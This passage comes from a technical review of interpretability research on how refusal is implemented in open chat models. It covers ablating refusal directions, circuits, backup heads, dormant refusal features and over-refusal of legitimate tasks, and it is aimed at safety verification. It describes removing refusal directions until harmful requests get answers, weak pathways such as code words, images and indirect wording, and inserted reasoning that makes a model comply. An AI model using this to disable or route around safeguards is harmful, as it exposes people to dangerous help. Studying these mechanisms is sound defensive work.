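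The size of the core depends on choices in the method. Ten of the 11 lists used the same pool of harmless prompts, which could make the lists more alike. Lists of 1,000 may also include many features that barely distinguish refused from answered prompts. In the steering experiment, the researchers built a direction from only the top ten features for each type of request. Adding it raised refusals, while random features had a much weaker effect, so some of the features influence refusal.

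A shared core would explain why different directions can all trigger refusal, but it would also be a common point of failure. One of the specialised features seemed to represent defamatory public messages in one dataset and requests for unsupported media in another, so a reviewer cannot assume that a "crime feature" guards only against crime.

### Three models, three ablation results

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, applied the same kind of ablation to three models and tested it on harmful requests that were not used to compute the directions.

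| Model | Refusal rate, intact | Refusal rate, direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 47.5% |

In Llama, about half of the refusals survived. They might depend on other components, or the ablation may have been less thorough than in the 2024 study. Reblitz-Richardson edited the weights of one layer in each model, whereas Arditi and colleagues erased the direction throughout the model. Ablation also made Llama worse at an unrelated task, choosing between moral judgements in 48 scenarios. Its accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while random ablations of the same size left it at about 75 per cent. The direction therefore carried something that the model also used to make moral judgements.

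The method used to remove a direction can even reverse the result. In another test on OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the activations at one layer without changing the weights. Refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100. The model started refusing 33 requests it had answered and answering 17 it had refused, and the text stayed coherent. Five random directions had no such effect.

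No single direction cleanly removed refusals in a fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in writing before it answers. One direction flipped 4 per cent of the refusals, another flipped none, and a third removed 88 per cent, but only by making the model incoherent.

### What the refusal signal depends on

Reblitz-Richardson also investigated which information leads a model to refuse. The main experiment tested OLMo on 42 pairs of matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. It used an interchange test, in which the experimenter copies part of the model's internal activity from its run on one request into its run on the other. If this changes the refusal signal, the copied part contains information that the signal depends on.

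Reblitz-Richardson limited the copied part to a set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral content. For a set of k directions, the result is

R(k) = change from copying only those k directions / change from copying everything

The same calculation for the model's moral judgement signal gives a comparison.

| Moral directions copied | R(k) for refusal | R(k) for moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
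| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

As the set of moral directions grew, it accounted for more of the judgement signal, but its share of the refusal signal stopped growing after three directions. Copying a single direction associated with harmful requests accounted for 0.33 of the refusal effect, more than all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo responds to perceived harm and makes little use of the broader moral content the model uses when asked to judge right and wrong.

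That conclusion is plausible, but the data don't firmly support it. The harm direction leaves two-thirds of the effect unexplained, so refusal must also depend on something else. With only 42 pairs, the difference between the shares of the refusal and judgement effects is uncertain. One estimate is 0.21, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson calculates that resolving the difference would take about 140 pairs. The test also measures internal signals, not whether the model refuses.

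In Llama, by contrast, the moral directions accounted for 0.85 of the refusal effect and 0.79 of the judgement effect, while the harm direction alone accounted for 0.59. Refusal in Llama seems to depend on broader moral content, which could be why ablating its refusal direction also damaged its moral judgement. Qwen's results fell in between. For GPT-OSS, the evidence that refusal depends on harm is only correlational.

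These results suggest a coverage problem, although this is an inference that the interchange test does not itself show. If refusal depends on a narrow harm signal, a model could fail to refuse harmful requests that do not produce the signal, even when it can recognise them as wrong. For example, someone might ask for a warm, patient letter persuading an elderly aunt to sign over her house. The model might condemn the plan if asked for a moral judgement, yet write the letter because nothing in the request resembles its usual examples of harm.

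OLMo's behaviour fits this inference. Reblitz-Richardson gave it requests that kept the same form while their purpose became more harmful, such as from a household budget to laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. The model refused only about 17 per cent of requests at the most harmful level. Karne's results also fit, because indirectly worded requests lowered the harm reading and often got answers. Neither experiment rules out other explanations, such as the model having learned to refuse financial requests less often. A direct test would select requests that the model classifies as wrong but that produce a weak harm signal, and count the harmful answers.

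### Refusals that depend on the task

A request type can also be defined by what the user wants done with a text. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared correct refusals of harmful requests with over-refusals, in which a model declines a legitimate task because the text sounds dangerous. For example, a model might decline to label the sentiment of a violent sentence.

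They found good evidence for a common harmful-refusal direction. They computed a harmful-refusal direction for each task and measured how much of the whole set a single best direction could capture. It captured 79.7 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, 78.9 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 73.5 per cent in Gemma-3-4B. Ablating a global direction in Llama reduced refusal of harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent. Over-refusal directions had less in common, but the difference was large only in Llama, where one direction captured 46.9 per cent of them.

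Some of these results come from small samples. The original five tasks yielded 75 harmful refusals, with only three each from two of the tasks. The overall rate also does not show whether the 20 per cent of requests that Llama still refused were concentrated in one or two tasks.

In a larger set of 12 tasks, Llama wrongly declined 36.7 per cent of legitimate translation requests but only 0.5 per cent of legitimate requests to shuffle a text's words. Safety testers might therefore also distinguish request pathways by task, since a model that is cautious about translating a dangerous text may readily process it in another format. However, these figures cover only legitimate requests, so they do not show how often the model complies with harmful ones.

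Maskey and colleagues also tried to remove over-refusals without weakening safety. Ablating the global direction cut over-refusal from 55 to 25 per cent, but also cut correct refusal of harmful requests from 65 to 20 per cent. A method that used a separate adjustment for each task eliminated over-refusal in their test, but correct refusals still fell to 30 per cent, less than half the original rate. A developer who uses such a method would therefore need to repeat the coverage tests.

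### Circuits for categories of harm

If each category of harm had its own refusal circuit, a tester would need to disable and check each one. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) looked for such circuits in six Llama and Gemma models, covering five categories: crime, hate, health, legal matters and sexual content. For each category, they compared how the model processed harmful prompts followed by a refusal opening with how it processed the same prompts followed by a compliant opening. They then selected the parts of the feed-forward networks that contributed most to the difference.

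The circuits were substantially shared across categories, which supports the idea of a common core. However, the method may exaggerate the overlap because the refusal openings were general templates, so the parts of the model that produce standard refusal wording would appear in every category's circuit.

The researchers used the circuits to strengthen refusal, not to ablate it. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing only the weights in the crime circuit raised refusal of harmful crime requests from 42.2 to 83.6 per cent and refusal of harmless requests from 1.2 to 2.6 per cent. Editing the same kind of weights without restricting the edit to the circuit raised refusal of harmful crime requests to a similar 86.0 per cent, but raised refusal of harmless requests to 15.4 per cent.

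These results do not show which parts protected the original model, because strengthening a circuit, like adding a direction, can produce refusals that the model would never have made. The refusal rates before editing are useful for judging coverage. Across the 30 combinations of model and category, the unedited models refused between 1.0 and 64.6 per cent of harmful prompts. Kasliwal and colleagues include borderline requests for legal and health advice among these prompts, so some of the answers may have been acceptable. Even so, the models' refusal rates were not similar in all categories, although the circuits for those categories overlap.

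### One direction or several

The 2024 claim of a single refusal direction is best supported as a claim about control, and in that form it has held up reasonably well. In many open chat models, removing one direction eliminates most refusals of harmful requests. The directions for different harmful categories are similar, and Maskey and colleagues captured most of the variation between tasks with one direction.

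As a description of everything that produces refusal, it has not. Half of Llama's refusals survived in Reblitz-Richardson's test, GPT-OSS had no single direction that worked, and the refusals that have little to do with harm often persisted after the ablation of a safety direction. Joad and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, which found that several independent directions can mediate refusal and together form a "concept cone". For directions r₁ to rₖ, a cone contains every vector of the form

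a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₖrₖ, with no aᵢ below zero

If activations anywhere in the wedge between two directions can trigger refusal, a researcher may find one effective direction and have no reason to look for others. Difference in means makes the others easy to miss because it returns only one vector for each pair of prompt sets. Some refusal features may also stay inactive until an experimenter suppresses others, so they would not appear in any list of directions found in the intact model.

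The two accounts are compatible if refusal has a large shared component and smaller ones that vary by model and type of request. That fits most of the results, including the high similarity between harmful categories and the incomplete ablation in Llama. It is unclear how much the smaller components protect against harmful requests, because much of the evidence for them comes from incomplete or impossible requests and Joad and colleagues' ablation figures conflict.

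If one component produces nearly all refusals of harmful requests, an attack that suppresses it could expose every category. If there are several components, some categories may survive such an attack, but ablating the whole mechanism is harder. Suppose a tester ablates the main direction and compliance with harmful requests rises from 3 to 90 per cent for fraud but only from 3 to 10 per cent for weapons. The weapons result might mean that the model lacks the knowledge to help, or it might equally mean that a second refusal component is still active and the tester has not ablated the whole mechanism.

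To distinguish these possibilities, the tester could compute a direction from weapons requests alone and ablate both directions together, with random directions as a control. If the rate rose to 90 per cent, that would show that refusal had been protecting the weapons pathway too. If it stayed at 10 per cent, it would be more plausible that the model lacked the knowledge, though the tester might have missed a third component.

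A tester has to measure harmful compliance on every request type in the intact model, however many refusal directions it has, because the number of directions does not determine which harmful requests activate the safeguard. The number does affect how the safeguard fails and what an experimenter must disable to study it.

Most of this research used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Joad and colleagues warn that larger models may have more redundant refusal mechanisms. In models that reason before answering, the same request can end in refusal or compliance depending on the reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument into GPT-OSS's reasoning that a prohibited request was harmless, the model complied with 6 of 10 requests it had been refusing, or 5 of 10 in a repeat. Inserting the opposite argument made it refuse all 7 harmless requests in the test. A tester therefore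 has to consider such a model's reasoning as well as the wording of the request.

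## Cutting single internal routes and finding their backups

Erasing a refusal direction removes a signal from every component that might read it, but doesn't show which components send the signal, which act on it, or whether the same information can reach the output another way. Researchers study these questions by cutting individual connections. The results are easy to misread because a model can keep behaving normally after losing a connection it had been using.

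### Path patching, step by step

Path patching changes the signal on one connection and leaves the others alone. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that this lets researchers measure how components affect each other.

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Researchers measure performance on this task by subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, so a margin of zero means the two names are equally likely.

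To test the connection from component A to a later component B, a researcher needs this clean prompt and a corrupted copy with one relevant detail changed. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice", for example, removes the repetition that shows which name to rule out. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the margin and every component's output.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save A's output.
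3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace A's clean output with its corrupted output in B's input only.
4. Let the later layers finish, and measure how far the margin has moved.

The third step is possible because B reads from the residual stream, which is a sum that includes A's output. The researcher subtracts A's clean output from B's input and adds the corrupted one. Components between A and B keep their clean outputs, so the change reaches B only through the direct connection.

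Suppose A outputs 4 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. A adds its output directly to the margin, and B adds twice what it receives from A.

Clean run: 4 + 2 × 4 = 12

Corrupted signal from A to B only: 4 + 2 × 1 = 6

Corrupted signal from A everywhere: 1 + 2 × 1 = 3

Replacing A's output everywhere lowers the margin by 9, with 6 coming through B and 3 through the direct path. In a real model, the effects of separate paths often don't sum to the total effect.

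*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the method to test claims about where a behaviour is located. For example, if a signal travels only through five particular connections, corrupting all the others together should make little difference to the behaviour.

Testing connections one by one is slow. A common shortcut estimates all the effects together from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a signal changed slightly. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that includes both approaches. Finding and scoring a name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small took 66 seconds with a gradient method and 3,322 seconds with a search that removes connections one at a time.

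### Faithfulness and completeness

Once researchers have assembled the important connections into a circuit, they check whether it explains the behaviour. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour after the researchers ablate everything outside it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit C in a model M as

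f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the full model's margin, m(C) is the margin with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) is the margin with every component ablated. If these are 2.5, 2.1 and 0.5, then f(C) = 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80 per cent of the behaviour.

The score can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that lower the margin. Mueller and colleagues therefore distinguish between finding the components that help a behaviour, where a higher score is better, and finding everything that affects it, where a score of 1 is best. Someone verifying refusal needs to find everything that affects it, because a component that pushes the model towards answering could help explain why it failed to refuse.

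Wang and colleagues also test for completeness. Removing any subset K of the circuit's components should have the same result in the circuit as in the full model:

m(C without K) ≈ m(M without K), for every subset K of C

Suppose a circuit includes head A but not its backup B. Removing A lowers the circuit's margin from 2.1 to 0.5. The full model still has B, so its margin falls only from 2.5 to 2.3. The circuit is therefore incomplete, even though it was faithful before the removal.

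Nobody can check every subset of a large circuit. The name-completion circuit has 26 attention heads, which gives 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million. At one subset per second, checking them all would take more than two years. A circuit with 1,000 connections has about 10³⁰¹ subsets.

Researchers can test a sample of subsets, but may miss the one that matters. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test from earlier work, removing the entire circuit from the model and measuring how much the behaviour deteriorates. A circuit can pass this test and still lack important parts, depending on how its components combine.

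### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues describe three ways a component can combine its inputs. An AND gate needs all of them, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. The table gives the output for two inputs, A₁ and A₂, using the values from their toy model. In the ADDER gate, A₁ contributes 1 and A₂ 1.5.

| A₁ | A₂ | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
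| On | Off | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Off | On | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose A₁ and A₂ both detect harmful requests and feed into an OR gate, whose output of 1 triggers a refusal. The model still refuses if an experimenter removes only A₁ or only A₂, so each test would suggest that the removed part made no difference. Removing both stops the refusal.

With an AND gate, removing either input stops the refusal. This makes the gate fragile, since an attacker has to suppress only one input, but easy to discover. An OR gate protects the model better but is much harder to find by testing parts separately.

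The interaction effect expresses the difference as a number. If d₁ and d₂ are the drops in output from removing each input alone, and d₁₂ is the drop from removing both, then

interaction = d₁₂ − d₁ − d₂

| Gate | Drop without A₁ | Drop without A₂ | Drop without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

A positive interaction means that the parts can compensate for each other, while a negative one means that they depend on each other, so removing the second after the first has little further effect. For an ADDER gate, the effects of removing each part alone exactly predict the effect of removing both.

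Testing pairs can miss backups. If any one of three inputs is sufficient, removing one or two of them has no effect. Testing every triple takes many more runs than testing every pair. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

The gates also show how an incomplete circuit can pass the usual tests. A circuit can be perfectly faithful with only one input from each OR gate, because one is enough to produce the output. A circuit that includes only one input from each AND gate can pass the test that removes the whole circuit from the model, because removing that input disables the gate.

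### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Researchers can test a connection by corrupting only its signal in a clean run and measuring what breaks, or by restoring only its clean signal in a corrupted run and measuring what recovers. For refusal, the clean run might use a harmful request that the model refuses, and the corrupted run a harmless request with nearly the same wording.

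| Gate | Corrupt one input of a clean run | Restore one input of a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 0 |
| OR | Output stays at 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |
| ADDER | Output falls from 2.5 to 1.5 or 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 or 1.5 |

Researchers can find necessary inputs by corrupting a clean run and sufficient inputs by restoring a corrupted one. According to Chen and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits only corrupt clean runs, so they tend to miss the redundant inputs of OR gates.

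A step-by-step search can find one of those inputs. If the researcher removes A₁ and the output does not change, A₁ stays out of the circuit. Removing A₂ then stops the output, so A₂ stays in. If the researcher starts with A₂ instead, the circuit keeps A₁. Two searches of the same model can therefore give different circuits, each missing part of the protection.

Gradient methods score both inputs to the toy model's OR gate as unimportant when both are on. The gate's output is 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where x is the sum of the inputs. With both inputs on, x is 2, so a small change in either one doesn't affect the output, and the gradient is zero.

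Chen and colleagues propose testing connections by both corruption and restoration. They classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only corruption reveals it, an OR gate if only restoration does, and an ADDER gate if both do. In GPT-2 small, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, while AND gates usually combined different functions. Removing circuits found by the combined method damaged the model's performance more than removing conventional circuits with the same number of connections, as expected if the new circuits include more of the redundant parts.

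The classification depends on matching the sizes of the two circuits. If one contains many more connections than the other, some ADDER connections will look like AND or OR connections. The combined circuits also weren't noticeably more faithful than conventional ones, so a researcher who checked only faithfulness would have no reason to prefer them.

### Eight backups for three attention heads

The name-completion circuit has backups. Three attention heads, called name movers, write much of the signal for "Mary" to the output. In the intact model, *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures an average margin of 2.57 in favour of the correct name, or odds of about 13 to 1. Removing all three heads lowers the margin by only 0.28, to 2.29, or about 10 to 1.

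The drop of about a tenth understates how much the three name movers contributed to the preference, because eight other heads compensated for their loss. The combined direct contribution of those eight heads to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were missing.

To check that this increase sustained the behaviour, the researchers removed the three name movers again and fixed the eight backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Without the backups' response, removing the name movers would therefore have lowered the margin by about 0.85, three times the drop in the simple ablation. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so the interaction is strongly positive.

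The backups took over within a single run, without any retraining. Testing the eleven heads separately would have missed almost half of their joint effect. Finding them by trying every set of eleven would be infeasible, because 144 heads form about 9 quadrillion such sets.

### Conditional co-ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation* offers a cheaper search for researchers who already know the main components. It measures the effect of ablating each remaining component twice, once with the main set S working and once with S removed. The score for a component u is

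score(u) = (size of u's effect with S removed) − (size of u's effect with S working)

The size of an effect is the average squared change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. A backup should score highly because it matters more once S is removed. A component scores zero if it is irrelevant or equally important with and without S.

For 141 candidate heads, the method needs 284 evaluations of the test prompts, with two for each head, plus one for the intact model and one for the model without S. This took 5.7 seconds on GPT-2 small. The method took six minutes on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads.

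The paper also proves that measurements of individual components in the intact model can fail to identify a backup. The proof uses a simple model whose output is

output = q + (1 − q)b

The main set supplies q, which is 1 when the set works and 0 when it is missing. The backup's activation is b. An irrelevant component, n, does not appear in the formula. Both b and n equal 1 until someone ablates them.

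While the main set works, q is 1 and the output is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating the backup therefore changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to b, 1 − q, is zero. The irrelevant component n has the same activation, gradient and lack of effect, so no score based on these measurements can distinguish it from the backup. Once the main set is removed, the output equals b, so ablating the backup lowers it from 1 to 0, while ablating n still does nothing.

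This formula is an OR gate with inputs q and b. The proof shows that a backup can be perfectly hidden, but not that real backups are. It also doesn't rule out finding the backup by reading the weights or by studying how components behave together. In GPT-2 small, a method based on which heads are active together ranked the known backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did, but removing the heads it selected was a poorer match for removing the real backups.

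The paper compares rankings by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Conditional co-ablation had an AUC of 0.941, while the best standard score from the intact model had 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after removing S, without subtracting their effect before removal, gave 0.758. Only 8 of the 141 heads are backups, so a ranking with a high AUC can still have false positives near the top. Conditional co-ablation's average precision, a stricter measure that depends on the top of the list, was 0.557.

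The result also depended on which heads were removed. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose 16 that did similar damage at a similar depth. Removing those sets recovered the backups with an average AUC of 0.40, which is worse than chance, so general damage to the model does not explain the ranking.

Adding the eight highest-scoring heads to the circuit made it more complete. After removing the three name movers, the researchers compared how far the margin fell in the circuit and in the full model. The difference between the two falls was 0.47 for the original circuit, 0.24 with the eight heads added, and 0.50 with random heads added instead. This is the completeness test for only one subset K, so other subsets could still expose a gap. Choosing the heads with the largest effects after the removal gave an even smaller difference, 0.18, but those heads matched the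 known backups less well.

Evidence from other circuits is weaker. The scores correlated positively with a separate measure of compensation in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Adding the selected heads to a circuit worked better than adding random heads in all eight other models, and better than adding the next most obvious heads of the same type in five of them.

### Dormant backups or standing counterweights

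Researchers call this compensation self-repair. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that later layers of the model Chinchilla 7B compensated for the loss of earlier ones, and named this the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to the steps that rescale a model's activations, and part to neurons that normally counteract an earlier attention head's output but do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair probably had no single mechanism.

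Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have one. On their account, the compensating component was already working against the main component in the intact model, and the ablation releases this opposition rather than switching the component on.

They tested the idea by varying the main component's signal gradually. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false partner. A dose λ sets the signal. At λ = 1 it has its normal value, at −1 it has the value from the partner statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. The contribution of another component to the correct verdict is then approximately

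E(λ) = own + γλ

The number γ measures how strongly the component responds to the main signal, and "own" is the contribution it makes regardless of that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the contribution is −1 in the intact model, 0.5 at the midpoint and 2 with the signal reversed. An experimenter who compared only the first two values would think that a backup had activated, although the component's response was linear throughout.

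Across four models, 68 of the 81 components that the main signal could reach had a reliably nonzero γ, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers fitted each line at three doses and tested it at doses in between, where the typical error was 9 per cent of the component's range. The strength of the response correlated with how well the main component's output matched the later component's input weights, so it could be partly predicted without ablation. In the name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads that the test could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

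This is good evidence that some apparent backups are active all along, but it does not entirely replace the older explanation. Three of the ten heads did not follow the law, and the main experiments cover a single kind of question with a one-word answer. The straight line also holds only within the normal range of the signal. It is unknown whether it describes refusal, which spans many words.

The two accounts imply different scores under conditional co-ablation. A true backup has a larger effect once the main set is removed, so its score is positive. But if a counterweight's opposition shrinks from −1 to −0.3, its effect is smaller and its score is negative. The behaviour recovers in both cases, so a verifier who looks only at the highest scores could miss compensation from a component whose opposition has weakened.

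On either account, the drop after a single ablation is a poor measure of what the component was doing, because it combines the loss of the component with the response of everything that depends on it.

### Refusal features that start out silent

There is also some evidence of hidden backups in refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find sets of features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B whose ablation made the models answer harmful prompts. They then found that 77 of these supposedly critical features in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on those prompts.

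When the researchers left the silent features out of the ablation, it worked on far fewer of the 861 prompts. The number fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. A silent feature is already at zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing by itself. The researchers attribute the drop to some silent features switching on when the active ones are ablated and preserving the refusal.

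A further test supports this. When the researchers ablated only the active features in Llama, 74 per cent of the redundant features became active. As a control for the whole procedure, they ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Llama then answered none of the harmful prompts, and Gemma answered five.

It is less clear what the silent features represent. In Llama, nearly all of those that switched on did so at the start-of-text marker, and the automatic labels for about 31 per cent of the redundant features concerned punctuation or programming syntax. Some may normally play no role in refusal and have responded only to the unusual activations that the ablation produced. When the researchers strengthened the features, Gemma refused to discuss the benefits of meditation, but Llama only produced garbled sentences with extra "no"s. The evidence for dormant refusal features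 is therefore stronger in Gemma.

Dormant features do not show that the intact model refuses more kinds of request, because a backup that responds to the loss of a refusal signal may have no effect on a request that never produced one.

### From detecting harm to refusing

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, tested one route in six models. They first compared pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model", to look for detection heads, which attend more to the word that makes a request harmful. They also identified refusal heads and, in the feed-forward networks, safety neurons, both of which write along a refusal direction while the model answers.

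Ablating the detection heads weakened the refusal heads, while ablating random heads had little effect. This result could also occur if both groups depended on some earlier component. The researchers therefore swapped only the detection heads' output between the harmful and neutral runs, and measured how much of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution the swap explained.

| Model | Neutral signal in the harmful run | Harmful signal in the neutral run |
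|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama-2 | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 59.8% |

The route exists in at least five of the models, but replacing the harmful signal with a neutral one removed at most about a third of the difference. In Llama-3 it removed almost none, and Chu and colleagues suggest that this model's pathway is more diffuse or that information partly bypasses the detection heads.

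In every model, inserting the harmful signal had a larger effect than removing it. A pure ADDER gate would give equal percentages in the two columns, and a pure OR gate would give 0 and 100. The results lie between these, which suggests that other routes perform some of the same function as the detection heads. Chu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and the other routes may include detection heads that their selection left out. Still, anyone who tried only the first swap on Llama-3 could easily dismiss a set of heads that can produce part of the refusal signal.

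The experiment measures the refusal heads' internal contribution, so the percentages are not shares of refusals, and still less of harmful answers prevented.

In another experiment, the researchers strengthened the components and measured the share of safe responses under attack. The results for Llama-3 under the strongest of the three attack settings show that tests of single components can be poor predictors of the result when components are tested together.

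| Components strengthened | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Detection heads | 37% |
| Refusal heads | 54% |
| Safety neurons | 23% |
| Detection heads and refusal heads | 89% |
| All three | 27% |

The separate gains are 23, 40 and 9 percentage points. If they added up, strengthening all three would give 86 per cent safe responses, but the actual figure was 27 per cent. Safe responses to plain harmful requests also fell, from 100 to 91 per cent. Perhaps the combined change pushed the model's activations outside their normal range. A developer who approved each change separately would have shipped a much weaker defence than expected.

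### Circuits that work only inside the model

A circuit can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. In CircuitKIT, the patching test sets the components outside the circuit to their values from a corrupted prompt, while the isolation test removes those components. A score of 1 on either test means the circuit recovers the model's full behaviour. Seth and colleagues applied both tests to name-completion circuits in six models.

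| Model | Patching | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.914 | 0.542 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 | 0.244 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.000 | 0.799 |
| Phi-2 | 0.977 | 1.000 |

The patching scores are high throughout, but the isolation scores range from 0.244 to 1. During patching, the corrupted prompt is still an ordinary sentence with the same grammar and layout, so the components outside the circuit still process these normally. The circuit needs to carry only the information that differs between the two prompts. In isolation, the circuit loses the support of those other components.

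The settings matter too. Another run on GPT-2 small, with a circuit of 46 components, scored 0.97 under patching and 0.33 in isolation.

For a refusal circuit, a high patching score would mean that the circuit carries most of the information that distinguishes a harmful request from its harmless counterpart. If the isolation score were low, the circuit would depend on other parts of the model to turn that information into a refusal. A verifier could not treat it as a self-contained safeguard, because changes to those other parts, such as from further fine-tuning, might disable it.

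A high score does not show that a circuit is unique either. One method in Seth and colleagues' comparison produced a name-completion circuit for GPT-2 small that scored 0.894 under patching and 1.000 in isolation. Of its 15 highest-ranked components, 12 were feed-forward blocks and none was among the attention heads in the usual account of the task. If two different circuits can both reproduce a refusal, a verifier who protects or tests one of them learns little about the other.

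### Joint cuts on each request pathway

To find out how much protection is redundant, a verifier can start by removing the components that seem to matter most, such as the main refusal heads, and use conditional co-ablation to look for others that become important without them. The verifier can then add those to the removed set and repeat the search, reusing measurements from the intact model so that later rounds take less compute. The search should also consider components with strongly negative scores. Each joint ablation needs its own random control of the same size.

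The answer may differ between kinds of request, since a backup that takes over when one pathway is cut may not do so when another is cut. The table shows harmful-compliance rates for a hypothetical model in which two internal routes, A and B, can each trigger refusal.

| Disabled | Plain requests | Requests in code words | Requests inside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 4% | 80% |
| Route A | 3% | 75% | 80% |
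| Route B | 2% | 4% | 80% |
| Both | 90% | 78% | 81% |

On plain requests, each route can back up the other. Cutting them separately raises harmful compliance by 1 point and 0 points, while cutting both raises it by 88. The interaction, which is the increase beyond the sum of the separate effects, is therefore 87 points. A verifier who made only single cuts would wrongly conclude that neither route mattered.

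Requests in code words activate route A but hardly ever route B. With both routes intact, the model is almost as safe on this pathway as on plain requests, but it has no effective backup, and an attack that suppresses route A would raise harmful compliance to 75 per cent. Cutting both routes together would not reveal this weakness, because the results on the two pathways look similar, so the verifier also needs to cut each route separately.

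Requests inside images activate neither route. With no refusal for a backup to preserve, harmful compliance is already 80 per cent before any cut.

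## Which parts of a model carry the effect of safety training

Experiments that cut internal pathways start from a finished model. Researchers can also start from safety training, measure its overall effect, and then work out how much of that effect each group of components accounts for.

### Comparing a model before and after safety training

The usual measurement sends the same harmful requests to copies of the model saved before and after the training. The drop in harmful compliance is the total effect. Another method works on the weights:

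τ = trained weights − earlier weights

new weights = trained weights − ατ

Reversing the change at full strength (α = 1) restores the earlier model, which makes this the same experiment as the before-and-after comparison. Reversing the change at a lower strength, or in only some layers, can show where the effect lies.

Adding or subtracting τ can affect more than safety. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) adds such a difference to models that have lost some of their refusals in later fine-tuning, obtaining τ by training a chat model further on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. In a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on mathematics, adding τ raised the average refusal rate from 77.5 to 96.7 per cent. In a medical assistant, adding τ at a strength of 0.2 raised refusals on one benchmark from 57.5 to 72.0 per cent, but at full strength refusals fell to 13.5 per cent and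 accuracy on medical questions fell from about 50 to 20.7 per cent. Subtracting τ could damage a model in the same way, and the experimenter might mistake the damage for a loss of safety.

The before-and-after comparison has the same weakness, because the training may also change how helpful the model is and how well it follows instructions. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of alignment training from those of additional training in general. To narrow the problem, they compared copies of OLMo-3-7B saved after successive training stages. As alignment training went on, the weights behind harmful answers became easier to remove without harming factual accuracy, especially after the stage that used preferences. But each stage added ordinary training along with the safety examples. A cleaner control would give a second copy the same amount of training on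 similar data without those examples.

Either model can make the comparison misleading. The "before" model may already refuse some requests, as the models in Yu and colleagues' SafeEvo study did before any safety training. The "after" model may give answers too incoherent to judge, a problem that *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) documents in fine-tuned models.

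### The claim about toxic neurons

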